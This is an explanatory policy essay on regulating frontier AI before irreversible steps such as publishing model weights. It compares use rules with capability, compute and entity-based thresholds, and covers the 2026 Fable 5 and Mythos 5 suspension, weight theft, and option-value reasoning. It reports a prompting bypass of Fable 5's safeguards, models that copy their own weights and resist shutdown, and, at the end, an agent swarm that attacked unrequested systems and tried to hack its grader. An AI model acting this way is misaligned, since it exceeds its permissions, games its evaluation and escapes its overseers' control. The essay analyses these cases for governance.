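# Regulating AI before irreversible steps: use rules, capability thresholds and arms-control limits

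## The choice between regulating uses and regulating capabilities

Much of the current debate about AI regulation concerns general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions in biology. Legislators have to choose whether to write rules about what people do with the model or about the model itself and what it is able to do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) treats this choice as central to policy on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

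Choosing between regulating uses and regulating capabilities is harder when a developer takes a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. The central questions are whether rules should apply before such steps, and whether a model's uses or its capabilities should trigger them. Some people would regulate uses, setting duties for anyone who uses AI to lend money, hire staff or attack a network, and leave the underlying technology alone. Others would regulate capabilities, imposing extra duties or a halt once a model can do something dangerous, whatever its users intend. A third proposal is to limit AI as states limit weapons, by agreeing in advance on things that no state will build, deploy or pass on. A fourth is to wait for evidence of harm and then legislate.

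The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the difficulty of deciding whether to wait for more evidence before acting. Early action can entrench rules that do not work, and delay can leave people exposed to harm. What counts as evidence is also disputed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, includes modelling, simulation and the history of other technologies as well as harms that have already happened.

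### From training to adoption

A general-purpose model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a common measure of the effort. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model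 without repeating the training.

Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of the next stages. The dates come from its *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model and its tests. Anthropic saved several "snapshots" of the model during training and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Early signs in training suggested unusually strong general abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to gain assurance that the model would not damage its own systems. Staff got access to an early version on February 24, 2026.

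Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. A model at this stage is already doing work, although outsiders may not know that it exists. Kwon and Casper point out that in-house models often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. For example, an internal research system may be able to change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

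Developers and governments use capability tests to find out what a model can do. They give the model tasks of known difficulty and record how many it completes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of cyberattack skills. In one, each model gets five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from novice level to problems for people with ten or more years of experience. In another, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

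The simulated network has no active defenders, so a high score there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company then decided against general release, though its written safety policy did not require this. On April 7 it announced that a limited set of partners that maintain important software would get access, for defensive security work only.

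Mythos Preview is hosted on its developer's servers and users never hold the weights, so the developer can withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government ordered it on June 12, 2026 to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Within weeks it had brought Fable 5 back and, with government approval, restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

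Anthropic keeps its weights private, so the example for the open-weight release stage is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model's cyber skills and found them significantly weaker than those of the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

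Once weights are public, anyone can download them, alter them and run them on private machines. The developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or recall the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Some of the paper's contributors work at Z.AI, which itself publishes the weights of its frontier models. Open models also follow closed ones quite closely. AISI put the lag in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later gave an estimate in the same range.

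Businesses and public bodies that build open-weight models into their own work can keep sensitive data on the premises, and no supplier can change or retire the model they depend on. But this independence also makes faults harder to repair. The developer of a hosted model can correct a fault for all customers at once, whereas Tse and colleagues observe that a correction to an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. Heavy reliance on a few models, hosted or open, is a further problem. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, includes a comparison with the largest banks, which the state regulates at source partly because so many others depend on them.

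### A rule's trigger and its timing

Every rule needs a trigger, the observable fact that brings it into force, and a timing, the point in the model's life at which somebody has to comply. A legislature can choose these separately and combine them in many ways. People often confuse the two because use rules tend to take effect late and capability rules early.

Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025 but never passed, would have regulated AI by use. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made decisions that materially affected people's access to things like banking, healthcare or jobs. A capability threshold instead applies when a system reaches a stated level of ability, as established by tests or expert judgement. A compute threshold uses the number of training operations as a substitute for ability. *Governing AI Beyond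 the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses the one in the EU AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Entity-based rules depend on features of the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI.

A rule can apply to an AI system before training, before internal use, before release or only after harm. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies must give the regulator their trial protocols before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. AI laws, by contrast, mostly create duties when a company releases a system to outsiders.

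A rule with almost any trigger can take effect early or late. A use rule could require a hospital to get a permit before it switches on a diagnostic system, and a capability rule could require a developer to report test results some months after release. Legislators can also use more than one pairing of trigger and timing. Opponents of rules for frontier models often argue that the state should regulate uses and leave the technology alone. *From Turing to Tomorrow* replies that many fields already combine rules at several stages of a product's life.

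The only real constraint on the combinations is that a trigger cannot work until someone can observe the fact it depends on. A company knows its research budget and planned compute before training starts. It learns what the model can do from tests during and after training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that abilities are hardest to establish during training. It learns how people use the model even later, and may never find out if the model is open-weight.

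The point at which a rule takes effect also determines whether it covers some models at all. Mythos Preview's developer began using the model internally six weeks before it announced access for partners. A rule that took effect at general release would not have applied at either stage, however dangerous the test results were.

### One cyberattack model under four rules

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. According to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026), researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Defenders want such a tool because they test servers by trying to break into them, but criminals can use the same methods.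 OpenAI first gave access to a select group of approved customers. The company rates the model's cyber abilities as "Critical" on its own scale, up from "High" for the previous cyber model, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

Four rules with different triggers would treat this one system as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | When somebody can know it | Effect on GPT-6 Cyber |
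|---|---|---|---|
| Use rule | A break-in without the owner's permission | When the attack happens or comes to light | Covers the intruder; leaves authorised testers alone |
| Capability threshold | Test results above a stated level | During or after training | Covers the model, whoever the customer is |
| Compute threshold | Training operations above a set number | Before training, from the plan | Depends on whether Astra's training counts |
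| Entity-based rule | The developer's yearly research spending | Before training, from the budget | Covers OpenAI and its work on all its models |

The use rule depends on whether the user has permission, since an authorised tester and an intruder may give the model identical instructions. OpenAI has tried to build part of that distinction into its product, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The capability threshold ignores permission, so its duties would apply even if every customer were an honest defender. A compute threshold does not measure hacking ability in particular, so it would also cover a model that had used the same number of operations learning to translate poetry. The entity-based rule can cover matters that no test of a model would reveal, such as how well OpenAI vets its staff or guards its technical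 secrets.

The results change if the attacker's tool comes from somewhere else. Suppose a small firm downloads GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and removes its safeguards. In AISI's tests, that model matched closed models that were 4 to 7 months older, and one long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46. The firm spends far too little to meet an entity-based trigger, and its own retraining would use far too few operations to reach a compute threshold. The use rule still covers any break-in the firm commits. A capability threshold could have applied to Z.AI before it published the weights, if the legislature had jurisdiction over the company.

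The same capability threshold for GPT-6 Cyber could apply before training, before internal use, at release or after harm. Before training, OpenAI has no test results for the new model, only forecasts and the preceding model's "High" rating. A rule that applies before internal use would make the company finish its tests before its staff use the model. If the rule applies at release, staff can use the model freely until then, and lawyers will have to decide whether access for a few approved customers counts as a release. A rule that applies after harm lets OpenAI launch when it likes and gives a court an actual case to judge. OpenAI could still shut off a hosted model at that point, but a developer that had published the weights could not recall the copies.

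## What makes a step in AI development irreversible

An irreversible step is an action whose effects those responsible could not realistically undo later. Publishing a model's weights is the standard example. In principle a government could search every computer in the world and erase each copy, but none could pay for such a search or get other countries to allow it. Whether a step can feasibly be undone also depends on who has to act. If a developer shares weights with a dozen partner firms and one refuses to delete them, the developer may face a long lawsuit, while a government with police powers could seize the firm's computers in a day.

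People apply the word "irreversible" to harms, to steps and to the loss of a government's ability to intervene. Any of these can occur without the others. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies, the harm is permanent, but the hospital can still switch the system off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the step is permanent even if nobody misuses the model. A government can lose its ability to intervene even if nobody is injured and no single decision causes the loss. For example, if AI chips gradually spread to thousands of unregistered owners, officials who later want to limit training will not know where the chips are.

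Whether a step is irreversible is a separate question from how severe it is. A cyberattack that stops a city's trains for three days is severe, but engineers can get them running again. Publishing one patient's medical file is much less severe but can't be undone.

Official wording sometimes groups changes that are very hard to reverse with changes that are permanent. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, lists features that contribute to a "systemic" risk. One of them, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers both permanent changes and those that take extraordinary effort, money or time to repair. The difference matters to a legislator choosing between early and late rules. A court can order a company to pay for a very expensive repair afterwards,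 but when no repair is possible, only a rule that applied earlier would have helped.

The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are not shorter for more permanent harms either. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a theft of weights, and ten for a death. This is probably because a fast warning can still limit an outage or the spread of stolen copies, but cannot help someone who has died.

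In *Beyond Remediation*, Duseja (2026) calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when restoration to "functional equivalence" is not feasible within the time that matters for governance. Functional equivalence means that a person or institution can do what it could do before, even if some things have changed. Under this test, a ruined reputation that takes 20 years to recover counts as irreversible, because the victim's career may be over by then.

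Duseja applies the criterion to misinformation, AI-generated defamation and large-scale job losses from automation, and proposes a different response for each kind of harm:

- Ordinary legal remedies would deal with harms that a company can repair.
- Strict liability, under which a producer pays whether or not it was careless, would cover irreversible harms that stay local.
- Technical precautions, such as records of where content came from, would apply in advance to irreversible harms that spread through society.
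- Economic transition policy would handle job losses, since these can occur when a system works exactly as intended.

The time limit is useful because the word "permanent" would leave out very slow recoveries. But the criterion covers only harms, so it excludes a published model that has hurt nobody, even if the model can't be recalled. Officials could also disagree about the relevant period, since a ministry can issue an order in an afternoon and a treaty takes years.

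### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test of whether a government can reverse the release of a hosted model took place in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

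On June 12, the US government imposed export controls through a Commerce Department letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut down Fable and Mythos for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's less powerful models stayed available.

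A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

So the developer of a hosted model can withdraw access within hours and restore it within weeks. Most customers still lost the models for more than two weeks, and one with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The restored model is probably close enough to functional equivalence by Duseja's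 standard.

The suspension could not take back what the models had written for users between June 9 and June 12. If any of it was working attack code, turning off the server did not delete users' copies. There is no public evidence of an attack using such code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to a harmful result.

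The order also could not remove similar abilities from other companies' models. Anthropic tested whether older and rival models could reproduce the reported technique's results. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was contesting the order and had an interest in this result. The result also covers only the tasks in the Amazon report, not everything Mythos 5 could do. Rivals did lag on harder offensive tasks, as The Decoder later reported of Kimi K3. A suspension does take those abilities off the market, but perhaps not for long. In mid-2026, AISI found that open models lagged by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

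This reversal was easier than others might be, partly because the models had been out for only three days, so few customers could have reorganised their work around them. A profession or public service takes longer to become dependent on a model, and withdrawing it then would be much harder. The developer also obeyed the order at once, while calling it a misunderstanding. If a company refused, or kept its servers in another country, a withdrawal would depend on the government's power to enforce the order as well as the company's ability to shut the models off.

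Those powers are uncertain even in the United States. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. A government may therefore lack clear authority to order a release reversed, even when reversing it is technically easy.

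European law grants a more explicit power. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. For a hosted model, a recall could closely resemble the events of June. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its official download page, but copies people had already made would remain.

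### Published and stolen weights

Expert bodies and developers largely agree that an open-weight release is irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it that way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks of released models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-model policy in several jurisdictions, finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release a model's weights.

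Tse and colleagues conclude that if a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem", because the developer can no longer act alone. Developers can monitor publicly hosted versions, share warnings about misuse and help each other respond to incidents. These measures may reduce the harm, but they can't retrieve the weights.

Once the weights are released, the developer also loses control of the safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Ordinary users do not need the skill to do this themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered version for everyone. A developer who releases weights therefore cannot limit access to skilled users and keep out careless or malicious ones.

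Still, not everyone who downloads a published model can make equal use of it. The largest models need substantial hardware and expertise to run, so their risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The danger from a release can also fall over time, even though the copies remain. If defenders use newer models to find and repair the software flaws that an old model could exploit, the old model becomes less useful to attackers.

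Publishing a model also has permanent benefits. A researcher can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, and a small language community can adapt a model that its developer has lost interest in. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to condemn a release, and most open models are harmless enough that no one will ever want to withdraw them. But a developer who misjudges the danger of a release cannot correct the mistake. Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each acceptable on its own, can together produce a large increase in risk.

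Developers can delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until it published them, the company could still have stopped the release.

Theft of a model's weights, like publication, is hard to reverse, and the developer may not know it has happened. Recovering one stolen copy does not show that no others exist. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allows that authorities might stop the spread if only a limited group has the weights. But they would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody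 had made another copy.

A theft by a single spy agency may do less damage than publication, because the agency has its own reasons to keep the weights secret, but the company that lost them still cannot reverse the theft. The security measures in the Code of Practice therefore apply beforehand. Signatories are to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and set alerts for copying to devices the company does not manage.

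### Whether a developer can undo training

A developer can delete a model after training it, but Barnett argues that this may not be enough to reverse the step, because other states could find it impossible to confirm the deletion. Developers usually train a frontier model as many identical instances on different hardware and save many intermediate versions, so ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Even a tamper-proof log of the training would not rule out a hidden copy, because someone might extract the weights through a side channel, reconstructing them from physical traces that a chip gives off as it works. This would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

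A company can delete a model, but it cannot yet prove to others that no copies remain. If it has kept a careful register of copies, it can erase all those it knows about and be fairly confident that the model is gone. A rival state has no reason to share that confidence, because a government that had hidden a copy could present exactly the same records. Training is therefore close to reversible for a company that needs to satisfy only itself, but with present methods it is irreversible for two states that must each believe the other has given up a model.

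One missed copy matters because, as Barnett notes, a small cluster of chips can run a model that took many thousands of them to train. A training site of that size is hard to hide, but a hidden copy could run in an ordinary server room, so inspectors would have to watch far more places. Even after every copy is deleted, the developers still know which methods worked and could train a similar model again, probably for less money.

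This kind of proof is unnecessary for most models. Barnett is concerned with "catastrophically dangerous" models, which include those that could directly cause large-scale harm, those that could substantially help to build such models, and those that someone could modify to do either. This broad definition makes the argument more cautious but harder to apply, because a developer may not know, even after training, whether someone else could turn its model into a dangerous one.

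### AI systems that copy themselves

A still harder case is a system that could obtain computing power, copy its own weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. Researchers call this set of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system could keep its own copies running, whereas published weights do nothing until somebody runs them. It might also spread to more servers while people search for it.

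Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme measures that governments might consider against such a system, such as disabling electronics over a wide area with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Neither would be certain to work; some data centres, for example, are shielded against such pulses. Even if one of these measures removed the AI system, the damage it caused, such as the destruction of hospitals' computers, would prevent a return to the earlier situation. The release would therefore still be irreversible by the definition at the start of this section.

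Barnett accepts that some systems with these abilities might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, much as some computer viruses are only a nuisance. A system with these abilities might also escape without anyone deciding to release it. The Code of Practice allows for this by defining exfiltration to include a transfer of weights out of secure storage by "the model itself" as well as by an intruder. In that case there would be no release decision to regulate, so a rule would have to apply to something people do earlier, such as giving the system access to its own weights or an open internet connection.

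### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

These cases all begin with a particular model, but a government can also lose its ability to intervene through many small changes. Barnett focuses mainly on this second kind of loss. For Barnett, the option to restrain AI exists as long as major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they decided that further frontier development was an unacceptable risk. Barnett assumes a treaty that bans training above a compute threshold and requires AI chips to be gathered in monitored data centres.

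Barnett describes 15 pathways, in four groups, by which governments could lose this option, and rates each as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of hardware governance | Evasion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | None |
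| Erosion of training thresholds | None | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, including running models for longer |
| Catastrophically dangerous models | None | None | Development; release; release of autonomous models |
| Political obstacles | Influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; weak enforcement | Public dependence and support; geopolitical change | None |

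The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and the paper does not derive them from estimates of cost. The rating for algorithmic progress is among the strongest. Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, and Barnett reports estimates from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 900 units of computing today and the law bans training above 200. At the low estimate, the same model needs 300 units after one year and 100 after two, which puts it under the legal limit. At the high estimate, it needs 15 units after one year. Lawmakers could lower the limit, but they could not make researchers forget a published method. If a method is still secret within one company, however, the government may have time to keep it there, so the rating is more accurate for methods that have already spread.

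Barnett is less consistent about chips. The table rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse, but the text says that widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The milder rating seems more accurate for now, because chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied at almost no cost, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. A government that had lost track of many older chips could still control the supply of new ones. Barnett also considers chips in hidden facilities easier to recover than chips scattered among many owners, if the effort has strong political support. "Effectively irreversible" would become more plausible if advanced chip production spread to many countries, or if better methods made it possible to develop advanced AI with a small number of old chips.

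Developing a dangerous model is rated almost impossible to reverse because it is hard to prove that the model has been deleted. Two governments could treat the same step as reversible if they trusted each other or found a reliable way to verify deletion. A technical advance could therefore do more to change this rating than that of any other pathway rated almost impossible. It would help less after a public release, because people who had never agreed to inspection would have copies.

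The "reversible" ratings are the easiest to misread. A government that refuses international inspections can quickly reverse that decision. But Barnett's table also marks which pathways can directly cause others, and both refusing inspections and evading chip monitoring can lead to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model. If a state refused inspections for two years and trained such a model in that time, letting inspectors back in would not remove the model. The influence of AI companies may also be harder to reverse than the table implies. Barnett expects these companies to grow richer and more powerful, to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. Voters and legislators could in principle reduce that influence, but they are the people the companies would be trying to persuade.

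Barnett recommends acting early, partly because governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it. The proposals would prepare for a possible halt without imposing one. Governments would locate existing AI chips, require tamper-resistant location tracking on new ones and keep chip production concentrated in a few places. They would also fund research on monitoring how data centres use their chips, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China would begin diplomacy by exchanging information, such as the locations of major data centres.

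Barnett describes the present costs of these measures as relatively small. This is more plausible for reporting duties than for the limits Barnett also suggests on direct chip sales to small buyers. Under those limits, a university or young company would have to rent computing from a large cloud provider and depend on its prices and terms. A legislature could repeal the limits later if they proved unnecessary, but some small buyers might have gone out of business by then.

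## Why irreversibility may justify acting before the evidence is complete

Barnett's proposals would impose costs now to guard against a loss that may never happen. The usual argument for accepting such costs has four premises:

1. Some steps are irreversible.
2. The loss from a mistaken step could be very large.
3. Waiting would teach something that could change the decision.
4. Waiting would cost less than the expected loss it avoids.

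If all four are true, a developer should delay the step, even if nobody has yet proved that it is dangerous. Economists developed the central idea in the 1970s for decisions about land.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when the consequences are uncertain. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but development cannot be reversed. Preservation therefore has an additional benefit, because the owner can still act on anything they learn in the meantime. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, a form of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

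In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they do not mind risk. Using averages leaves out the value of waiting, which lets a planner build the road if the news is good and keep the forest if it is bad.

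The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, notes that this reasoning requires a chance to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Later economists found that the result often fails when the decision is about how much to do and benefits do not rise in proportion to the project's size. It holds best for all-or-nothing choices. Publishing a model's weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result fits that decision better than one about how many data centres to build.

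### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish its weights now or one period later. A published model produces a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but it has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous, in which case the second period brings a loss of 150 instead. These numbers are invented and count benefits and harms to everyone.

Publishing now has an expected value of 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150), or 10 + 9 − 15 = 4. If the developer instead waits one period, learns whether the model is safe and publishes only if it is, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Waiting is better by 5, even though it gives up a period's earnings. An analyst who considered only publishing now would still approve it, because its expected value is positive.

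If the developer could undo the release, publishing now would be worth 19. The developer would earn 10 immediately, learn whether the model was dangerous and, if it was, withdraw it before the loss occurred. The danger is the same in both cases, but it justifies waiting only when the release is irreversible.

The answer also depends heavily on the probability of danger:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Publish now, irreversibly | Wait and learn the truth | Publish now, if reversible |
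|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 20% | −12 | 8 | 18 |

Waiting is the better choice whenever the expected loss it avoids exceeds the 10 it gives up, which is the case if the probability of the danger is above one in fifteen (about 7%). Two experts who put that probability at 2% and 20% would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same argument.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, use a very similar model to separate the value of learning from the net benefit of waiting, which had been confused. In the example above, a developer who waited but learned nothing would expect 9 − 15 = −6 from publishing late, and would do better never to publish, which is worth 0. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9. The net benefit of waiting is only 5, because publishing now was worth 4. Quasi-option value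 cannot be negative, but the net benefit of waiting can be, as it is when the probability of danger is 2%. Some irreversible steps are therefore worth taking at once, as Arrow and Fisher had already pointed out.

The example so far assumes that waiting reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous, but real tests are less reliable. Suppose that testing catches a dangerous model with probability *q* and never rejects a safe one. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of 150 × 0.1 × *q*. It is the better choice only if this exceeds 10, so *q* must be above two thirds. Wrongly rejecting safe models matters less in this example. If testing caught every dangerous model, waiting would still be better unless testing also rejected more than five ninths of the safe ones.

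The developer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop waiting. If *q* is 0.8 and the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2.2%. Waiting another period could avoid an expected loss of at most 3.3 but would again give up about 10, so the developer should publish.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which appears in many treaties and statutes, is a simpler and stricter legal version of the argument. In its strongest form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this form because it "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. A regulator who applied it to AI would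 have to stop a company from publishing a model because it might help criminals, and also from withholding the model because it might help hospitals defend their networks.

Sunstein's (2006) *Irreversible and Catastrophic* offers two narrower principles instead. The first is that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, much as Arrow and Fisher's owner accepts the loss from postponing development to stay flexible. The second supports special precautions against catastrophes, partly because people sometimes underestimate how much a very large loss matters even when it is unlikely. Politicians also tend to delay when precautions cost money immediately and the benefits come decades later.

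Sunstein also distinguishes risk, where regulators can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. This limits how far the worked example applies to AI, because regulators can use the table only if they know which row applies. A regulator who can't choose between 2% and 20% still knows that a mistaken release does far more harm than a mistaken delay. That is a reason to favour waiting, but only if the higher figure is a serious possibility. Without that condition, the same reasoning would justify guarding against every conceivable harm.

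The meaning of "irreversible" is also open to challenge. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. If a patient dies because a treatment arrives a year late, the delay has caused an irreversible loss. Sunstein distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the idea that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are unique in kind. The case for holding back a model rests mainly on flexibility, because a developer who waits can still publish next year. But a patient's death caused by the delay still counts against waiting.

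### Whether waiting teaches anything

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the book: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and, having an interest in keeping it, obstruct controls.

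Like the evidence dilemma, the Collingridge dilemma supports arguments both for and against early action. Collingridge's remedy was to make mistakes easier to correct. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He also advised against decisions that people cannot take in small steps. By that standard, a developer should prefer hosted access to publishing weights even before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

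Developers can object that they learn about a model by deploying it. Amazon researchers found the bypass in Fable 5's safeguards only after Anthropic had released the model. Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning", where people get the information only by taking the step, and they accept that it strengthens the case for some development. In the worked example, if only publication could reveal the danger, waiting would be worth 0 and publishing now would be worth 4.

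They reply by asking whether the information requires the step, and if so, how much of it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a few exploratory wells will do. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. Developers can often learn about a model through similarly limited steps. Suppose a hosted trial for a tenth of the customers earns 1 in the first period and reveals whether the model is dangerous. The trial followed by publication of a safe model is worth 1 + 9 = 10, more than either publishing now or waiting without a trial.

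A hosted trial does not show what outsiders will do once they can retrain the model. Giving the weights to a few trusted testers would help, but it would also increase the risk of theft.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

The value of learning is also central to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder published in September. Amodei thinks the pause that a well-known open letter called for in 2023 made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying alignment risks (the risks that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend) in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

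Current models do behave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers used it for alignment research. In the terms of the worked example, he is claiming that researchers could learn very little by waiting in 2023 but can learn a great deal by waiting now.

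Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that, around the summer of 2026, AI began to advance drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

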